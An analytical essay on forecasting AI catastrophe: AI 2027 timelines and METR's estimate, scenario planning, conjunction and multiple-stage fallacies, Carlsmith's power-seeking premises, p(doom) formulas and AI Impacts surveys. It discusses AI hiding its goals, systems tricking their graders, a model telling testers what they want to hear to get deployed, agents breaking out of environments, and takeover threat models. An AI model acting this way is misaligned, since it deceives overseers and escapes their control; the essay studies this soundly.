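The individual results behind the average vary widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, the team expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the team's 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

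A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, AI's boost to research speed was only 17% of what they had predicted. This is a serious objection because that boost drives everything in the story after 2026. One reply was that the leading AI companies' revenue has since overtaken the scenario's figure. High revenue suggests that customers find the systems useful, but it is indirect evidence of how much faster the companies do research.

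The 65% grade measures how fast events have moved compared with the story, not how likely the story is to be true. At that pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The grading also covers only 2025, a year for which the story mostly extended existing trends. Predicting revenue well is little reason to trust the story's prediction that an AI system will hide its goals from its makers.

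### The update of November 2026

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported forecasts that were only slightly earlier than before. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", moved the forecasts by years. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement at an ever faster pace.

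The main reason was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems and had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would bring progress to about 1.7 times its historical pace. When the team used a model to reproduce the trends in *AI 2027*, progress reached that pace around April 2027, so by this measure real progress is five months ahead of the story.

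They then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Their methods gave different dates:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only the simulated runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending recent gains in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
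| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. For AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is closer to AGI, their estimates range from 35% to 65% before 2028. The subtitle implies more certainty than these estimates do. The estimates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so allowing for a possible slowdown would lower them.

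The underlying estimate is also uncertain. METR called the 80% a guess, and Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version of the report. METR would not be surprised if total progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, it alone would raise the pace to between about 1.2 and 2.6 times the historical rate.

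The February date has a further problem. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Either the speed-up happened and the model was probably wrong, or it didn't and METR's estimate is too high, yet the February date relies on both the model and the estimate. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations depend less on the model, and most of them still point to 2027.

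Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that real work is messier than tests, and that the length of real tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it does in *AI 2027*. However, he uses little or no data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate is about Anthropic alone. AI could be greatly speeding up research at one company while still struggling with much of the ordinary work at another.

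### Scenarios for testing a policy

Other scenario writers care more about whether a policy would cope with several futures than about which future is most likely. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats a wide range of paths to 2030 as plausible. AI progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

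*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), goes into more detail, with five scenarios that each have two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and in whether one dominant actor or many competitors control the most advanced systems. CFG chose them for their variety as well as their plausibility.

In the scenario called Plateau, AI companies run short of good data, and their systems learn to trick the software that grades them. In one ending, "A bright winter", investors lose interest, but cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, spread AI's benefits widely. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", a last enormous training run succeeds, and a rival company soon publishes an equally capable model. By December 2027 a research collective has removed that model's safeguards, and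 hackers soon overwhelm small companies and local governments.

A government can use these two endings to test a plan to subsidise open-weight models. The subsidy alone does well in the first ending but makes things worse in the second. A subsidy combined with spending on cyber defence does reasonably well in both, and CFG recommends combining openness with stronger defences. If the defences are cheap, the government can choose this option without deciding which ending is more likely.

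Probabilities become necessary once protection is expensive. Suppose the defences cost €1 billion, would prevent €20 billion of damage in the "mayhem" ending, and would be useless otherwise. On average, they pay for themselves only if that ending is more than 5% likely. Choosing which scenarios to include also requires some judgement of likelihood. CFG considers futures without major disruption unlikely and includes no business-as-usual scenario, so its set can't show how a policy would perform without such disruption. Its dates can also be wrong. In Plateau, AI progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, which is the opposite of what METR reported from Anthropic.

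### How detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a study of how people judge detailed descriptions. They told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

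Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That doesn't explain the result of another of their experiments, with 115 professional forecasters, because nobody saw both options. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the prediction that required both events seem over three times as likely.

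A good storyline has the same effect, since each event helps to explain the next. But by the product rule, each added event can only lower the probability of the whole. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. A reader could reasonably accept each step, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one will probably fail. At 95% per step, the chance of all ten is about 60%, and at 80% it is about 11%.

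Detail makes a story less likely to come true, but it partly makes up for this by making the story possible to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade theirs because it contained specific figures and dates. A prediction that AI would "change everything" would have been much more likely to come true, but too vague for anyone to grade.

### When one story can stand for many

Kokotajlo never expected every detail to come true. In the LessWrong version of *AI 2027* he hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality". A defender can say that the storyline represents a family of similar futures, which together are much more likely than any one of them. If 4,000 people protest in Washington instead of 10,000, or OpenBrain's lead is shorter, the AI takeover could still happen. The AI Futures Project has written one such variation, in which two rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain.

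This reply works if the details that change don't affect the outcome. Suppose six of the ten steps in the earlier example are incidental, like the size of the protest, and the ending depends only on the other four. The family's probability is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%, nearly twice that of the exact story. Other routes to the same ending would make that ending more likely still.

The reply fails for steps that every story in the family shares. In the race ending, AI must become able to do AI research, this must speed up progress greatly, the resulting systems must have dangerous goals, and people must fail to stop them. Changing the names and dates doesn't make any of these steps more likely. If each of the four has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the family's probability is 66%, but if one has only a 30% chance, it falls to 22%. The committee's decision at the branch is also essential,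 since in the story a different vote leads to human survival. The date is essential too when someone uses the story to argue for 2027 in particular.

The same distinction helps to sort the criticisms. Dnes.bg reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. That description fits any scenario about the future, so it doesn't by itself identify a weak step in this one. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, who worked on the International AI Safety Report, argues that AI would need many more practical skills to handle the messy real world, and that inertia there would slow its effects. His objection applies to nearly the whole family of stories, because in every version AI systems must eventually do without human help.

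## Splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying

A forecaster can also leave out a storyline's characters and dates and multiply the conditional probabilities of the steps that every version of the story shares. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, chose 2070 as his deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

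### Six premises about 2070

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. A system could have all three properties without being AGI, for example if it was superb at hacking and persuasion but poor at most other work.

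| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
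| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. For the second figure, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be very useful but allowed a 20% chance that collections of narrow tools would do the work instead.

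Carlsmith's third premise compares the difficulty of building a safe system with that of building an unsafe one that looks good enough to deploy. The difficulty of building a safe system matters much less if unsafe ones fail their tests and nobody wants to deploy them. But makers might deploy an unsafe system because it hides its goals, because they overestimate how well they can control it, or because they fear losing to a less careful rival. Carlsmith gave the premise a 40% probability, partly because training AI not to seek power in visible ways might work well, and partly because companies that deploy unsafe systems would face regulation, liability and public anger.

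He gave the fourth premise a higher figure because it assumes the third. If unsafe systems are easier to build than safe ones and still tempting to use, somebody will probably deploy one. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less than the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States by one estimate. The fifth premise is therefore a large step, from a disaster the world could absorb to the permanent end of human control. People might respond to such a disaster with product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as some countries cut their use of nuclear power after nuclear accidents. They might also fail to cooperate, as they have on climate change.

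Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and thought he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises.

### A change of ten points per step

Suppose a reader raises each of the first five figures by ten percentage points and leaves the sixth alone. The product becomes

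75% × 90% × 50% × 75% × 50% × 95% ≈ 12%.

If she lowers the five figures by ten points instead, the answer falls to about 1.8%. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the probability of the third premise should be 30%, 40% or 50%, yet changes of this size to all five figures move the answer by a factor of more than six. Carlsmith tried his own low and high values and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

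An increase of the same number of percentage points raises the product more when a premise's probability is low. Moving a premise from 40% to 50% raises the product by a quarter, while moving one from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth. News about the pace of AI progress mainly affects the first premise. Someone who is certain of that premise and keeps Carlsmith's other five figures gets a product of about 8%, so shorter timelines alone would not lift it above 10%.

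### What the reviewers estimated

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on a draft and give their own probabilities, and twelve let it publish the results. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, about the same premises. By May 2023, the superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1%.

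The table shows five of the reviewers, with Carlsmith and the superforecasters' medians for comparison. The columns follow the order of the premises.

| | Possible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
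| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Moderate disagreements about individual premises multiply into an extreme one when they all point the same way. Kokotajlo's figures multiply to about 44% and Garfinkel's to about 0.4%, a gap of more than a hundredfold, though the two differ by no more than a factor of five on any single premise. Halving their disagreement about timelines would barely narrow the overall gap.

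The superforecasters gave higher figures than Carlsmith for the first three premises, which concern whether dangerous systems would be possible, useful and tempting. But they were more optimistic than he was that people would contain the damage, and gave disempowerment only a 5% chance. They also gave the last premise just 40%. Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to them on that one because it is largely a moral question, and being good at predicting events doesn't especially qualify someone to answer it.

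Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who writes for the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had underestimated the fourth premise and raised his estimate to about 4%. Shah used the same six premises as Carlsmith, so his result is close to Carlsmith's but doesn't independently confirm it. If the premises are the wrong ones, both estimates may be off in the same direction.

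### Is the product too low?

Kokotajlo and another reviewer, Nate Soares, suspected that the method itself pushes estimates down. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a person who lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a middling probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number.

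The standard example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Silver's reasoning implied that even after passing the first four, Trump would have at best a 50% chance at each of the last two, and so at most a 25% chance of passing both. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, his chance on prediction markets at that point was 75%, or about 87% per stage. Silver may still have been right that Trump's chance was low at the start. He more likely erred on the later stages, because if Trump had passed the first four, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

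*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, reproduces Yudkowsky's main point that forecasters must estimate each stage's probability as if every earlier stage had already happened. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI safety is equally likely to be hard or easy. Four things must go wrong for a catastrophe, and each has a 90% chance of going wrong if safety is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Before anything happens, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four together gives about 6%. But once one thing has gone wrong, safety is probably hard, so the next is more likely to go wrong. The conditional probabilities are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, and their product is about 33%.

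Carlsmith knew of this problem and tried to avoid it, which is partly why he gave his fourth premise 65%. Others cannot check whether he raised it enough. People may also be reluctant to give any premise 95% or more, in which case every extra premise lowers the final probability.

The third complaint is that the list leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system might seek power despite lacking one of Carlsmith's three properties. The product covers only catastrophes that satisfy all six premises, so it is a lower bound on the total risk from power-seeking AI, as Carlsmith says. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% is 21 percentage points above the product of his own figures, and missing routes could be one reason.

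Soares and Lifland objected to the content of Carlsmith's premises as well as their number. In his argument, humanity escapes if any one step fails. They think it is more natural to list what has to go right. Suppose lasting safety requires a technical solution, its adoption by every leading company, an adequate response to early warnings, and a stable settlement afterwards. If each has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones are met, humanity reaches safety only 41% of the time. Splitting either survival or catastrophe into stages makes that outcome look unlikely. The underlying disagreement is whether one success, such as shutting down a dangerous system, would end the danger or only postpone it.

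Multiplication is still a valid method. Yudkowsky had criticized Kaufman's estimates for cryonics, which means freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Kaufman responded that his probabilities had been conditional all along. Carlsmith tested his own result by merging his six premises into three. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

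### Is the product too high?

People who estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, or from two or three broad premises, may also overlook some of the steps it requires. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith gave this as a reason not to abandon splitting altogether.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break down the later part of the path much further. In their illustrative sequence, a failure must have serious effects in the real world, these must spread on a large scale, people must fail to intervene, and the world must fail to preserve what it needs or to recover. They argue that each transition needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that an AI system can cause serious harm doesn't show that scattered human populations couldn't survive and rebuild.

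Carlsmith's fifth premise combines several of these transitions into one probability. If a reader splits it into spread, failed intervention and failed recovery, and judges each 60% likely given the ones before it, the premise's probability falls from 40% to about 22%, and Carlsmith's total drops to just under 3%. To keep the premise at 40%, the reader would have to give each of the three about 74%.

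In principle, the number of steps doesn't affect the total. If 40% is the right figure for the whole premise, the right figures for its parts will multiply to 40%. The total changes only because people judge broad and narrow questions differently, and nobody knows which they judge better in this case. There is also no natural list of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which covers closely related ground, includes, for example, a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. A forecaster can reduce the risk of fooling herself by estimating the total both directly and in steps, then finding out why the answers differ.

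### A formula with two ways to fail

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add up two routes to catastrophe. Both start from transformative AI, by which they mean AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Their formula is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. Given that it arrives, p₂ is the probability that AI takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. Given a takeover, p₃ is the probability that the AI's goals conflict with long-run human flourishing. If they don't conflict at first, p₄ is the probability that the AI isn't corrigible, meaning it won't correct its goals if they later prove harmful. "Doom" covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment.

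With all four set to 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. The formula includes some of what Soares wanted, because after a takeover humans do well only if the AI is both aligned and corrigible. But it sets the risk from AI to zero if there is no takeover. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the total risk is higher because they ignore accidents and deliberate misuse.

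Growiec and Prettner also write that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts to estimate the four terms. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers can't be used for these terms because the conditional probabilities are different. Carlsmith asked about misalignment first and then about loss of control, while Growiec and Prettner ask about takeover first and then about misalignment. They instead chose illustrative values close to the p(doom) figures of well-known people, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to those people.

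Two of their examples have similar totals but imply very different futures. They use 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% to approximate the 10% to 25% given by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which produces 20%. For Elon Musk's 10% to 20%, they use 100%, 80%, 10% and 10%, which produces 15%. The chance of a takeover that turns out well, with explosive growth for human benefit, is about 11% with the first set of values and 65% with the second. Many other combinations would match the published figures equally well, so the match is no evidence that these values are right.

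### Starting from the catastrophe

Researchers can avoid multiplying a long chain of probabilities by assuming a catastrophe has happened and asking what caused it. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several routes was to have been the cause. The researchers were surveyed in August 2020, and 75 answered. A respondent who thinks the overall risk is 1% can give the same answers as one who thinks it is 50%, so the survey separates disagreement about the route from disagreement about the overall risk.

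The five named routes were

- a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- many AI systems that training has accidentally led to seek influence, and that eventually push humans aside
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people really want, so that humans permanently lose some influence over the future
- a war between humans that AI made possible or worse
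- deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

The median answers for these five were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Although the five medians were similar, individual respondents favoured very different routes. Every route was given 70% or more by at least one respondent, and nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Most respondents were also unsure of their own answers. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

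The first three routes, in which misaligned AI takes control or gains lasting influence, together had a median of 50%. Someone who accepts this figure and puts the risk from these routes at 5% would put the risk from all routes at 5% ÷ 50%, or 10%. Carlsmith's 5% can't be used directly in this calculation, because his argument covers a slightly different set of catastrophes and stops at 2070, while the survey question had no deadline. But the calculation shows why readers shouldn't treat an estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI as an estimate of the total risk from AI.

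The high figure for "other scenarios" is a problem for anyone who estimates risk by listing routes to catastrophe. Most of the scenarios that respondents described in that category had no public write-up, and forecasters may have neglected some important routes just because nobody had described them vividly. The scenario of a single hostile AI had received far more scrutiny than the others, and 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for it since entering the field.

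The survey is limited because its respondents worked mainly at organisations devoted to AI risk and some of the routes overlap. Its definition of an AI catastrophe also covered any disaster that better decisions about AI could have prevented, which could include a nuclear war that happened because nobody had built an AI able to stop it. At least one respondent was unsure whether to count such cases.

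### Would capable agents seek power?

The takeover routes and Carlsmith's middle premises rely on an idea called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals might all try to acquire them. Carlsmith thinks this separates AI from other dangerous technology, because an AI system might resist attempts to fix the problem, whereas nuclear contamination is only hard to clean up.

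In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would be useful to many agents but denies that this shows they would pursue it, especially to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To be dangerous, an AI system would have to care so little about such things that it was willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

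Thorstad agrees that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. But a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned and hardly a threat. The known failures are mostly small and come from simple systems. One agent, meant to minimise the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because its instructions are to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad put this idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it refused, replying that the point was to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that advanced systems are unlikely to take a badly worded goal so literally. He also argues that theorems about power-seeking, notably those of Alexander Turner and colleagues, don't prove the strong claim.

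Carlsmith's report, written five years earlier, contains the best reply. A capable system will know what its testers want to hear, and it has a reason to say it if good behaviour gets it deployed. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can recognise the right thing to do, but not that a more powerful agent would do it when it had a lot to gain. Thorstad's bank example has a similar weakness. It works only for an agent that already has scruples, and the dispute is about whether developers can reliably give AI systems scruples.

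Carlsmith's argument also requires less than Thorstad demands. His fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and his fifth adds up the effects of all of them, so no single system has to aim to rule the world. Thorstad could fairly answer that the third premise still requires such tendencies to be hard to avoid, and this is where the evidence matters most. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that early systems breaking out of closed environments would be an important warning. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did break out, which suggests that moral knowledge doesn't reliably keep an AI system within its limits, though what they did falls far short of disempowering humanity.

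The two men's views may be closer than their estimates. Thorstad's paper shows at most that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, and one could accept that and still give it a substantial probability. But in his earlier review of Carlsmith's draft, he put the third premise at 0.1%. Justifying a figure that low requires strong positive reasons to think safe systems will be easy to build, and a language model's good answers to moral questions are only modest evidence of that.

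Even if Thorstad is right, AI systems could gain control without seeking it, through the competitive pressure behind gradual disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner expect the same pressure to lead to an AI takeover.

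## What surveys of AI researchers find

Carlsmith published estimates from twelve reviewers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked several thousand AI researchers broader questions in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the series the largest and longest-running of its kind. The survey's best-known result is a median estimate of a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. In the newest edition, the median is 10%.

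### Who answers, and what AI Impacts asks them

AI Impacts emails its survey to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 it drew them from two machine-learning conferences, and since 2023 from five conferences and a journal. For the newest edition, it wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. It kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The respondents are experts in building AI, but Grace and colleagues warn that they may have no particular skill at forecasting or at judging how society will respond.

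In the main question about outcomes, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and consider its effect on humanity in the long run. They divide 100% among five possibilities:

- extremely good, for example because human flourishing grows rapidly
- good overall
- roughly neutral
- bad overall
- extremely bad, for example because humans go extinct.

The answers are therefore conditional on HLMI, but not on its arriving by a particular date. AI Impacts also randomly assigns each respondent one of several differently worded questions about extinction to see how much the wording matters. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), most questions have stayed nearly identical since 2016, so the editions can be compared.

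### Four editions

| Edition | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour | Extremely good outcome (median) | Extremely bad outcome (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 20% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 10% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | not reported | not reported |

Some accounts give the second edition's HLMI date as 2059. Grace and colleagues explain that small changes to their code and data cleaning later moved the date to 2060.

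*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. This happens because the respondent in the middle for one outcome is usually not in the middle for another, so the five medians together don't describe any one respondent's view.

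By 2022 the median for an extremely good outcome had halved, while the median for an extremely bad one was still 5%. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance. Across the whole sample, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so it could be accurate to report both that most AI researchers are optimistic and that most see a real chance of catastrophe.

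Researchers became less worried by two measures as AI improved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, even though their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts added four publication venues to its 2023 sample, but respondents from those venues held much the same opinions as the rest.

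AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026. Portfolio reports that respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts also combined the three versions of the extinction question. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

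Researchers as a group became slightly more worried between 2023 and 2024, although the median doubled from 5% to 10%. Most of that increase comes from people answering in round numbers. If few respondents choose anything between 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% until half of all respondents say 10% or more, and then it jumps. Across the three versions, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The mean for the general version rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

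The 2024 respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. 34% chose a faster pace, 34% chose a slower one, and 29% chose the current speed. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9% in a year. More respondents agreed about safety research, with 72% saying it should have a higher priority, compared with 49% in 2016.

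All these answers are old by the standards of the field. The researchers gave them before the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* and a year and a half before the Hugging Face incident, so the answers can't show what researchers think about either.

### How the wording moves the answer

In 2023, everyone who finished the survey estimated the probability of something like extinction twice, once when dividing 100% among the five outcomes and once in a separate question.

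| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Number of answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run effect, when dividing 100% among five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

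The median in the second row, for extinction through loss of control, is twice the median for extinction from AI of any kind, even though the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more likely. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, with the named cause making the disaster easier to picture, but the evidence for that effect here is weak. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance was 51% for loss of control and 47% for AI of any kind, a gap that could be due to chance in samples of this size. The medians exaggerate the gap because one share is just above half and the other just below.

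The last row shows a clearer effect, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Their mean probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, against 16.2% for the general extinction question. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because "extremely bad" is a broader category than extinction or severe disempowerment, and because only the "extremely bad" question assumes HLMI and most routes to extinction require very capable AI. A likely explanation for the lower figure is that the five-outcome format also shows respondents the good outcomes, and they can raise the probability of the worst outcome only by lowering that of another.

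Dates are at least as sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take until HLMI had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability by the end of each. The first group put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the dates even more, and has done so in every edition of the survey. In 2024 the date for full automation of labour (occupations) was still 56 years later than the date for HLMI (tasks).

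These comparisons are a reason not to take any single figure too literally. "Around 5% to 10%" is a fair description of the median researcher's answer, but a change from 5% to 7% between two surveys with different wording would mean very little.

### Why the median was 5% and the mean 16%

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean of 16.2% is sensitive to this spread. The top 5% of respondents, who answered 70% or more, contribute at least 3.5 percentage points to the mean, while the lower half, who answered 5% or less, contribute at most 2.5 points.

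A survey's average can depend on whether it is a mean or a median. If five researchers answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the mean would be about 23% and the median 5%.

A third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. The odds for the five answers are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives

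(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.065,

and turning this back into a probability gives 0.065 ÷ 1.065, or about 6%. This is the geometric mean of odds.

The three averages react differently when one person changes her mind.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 23% | 5% | 6% |
| The highest rises from 90% to 99% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
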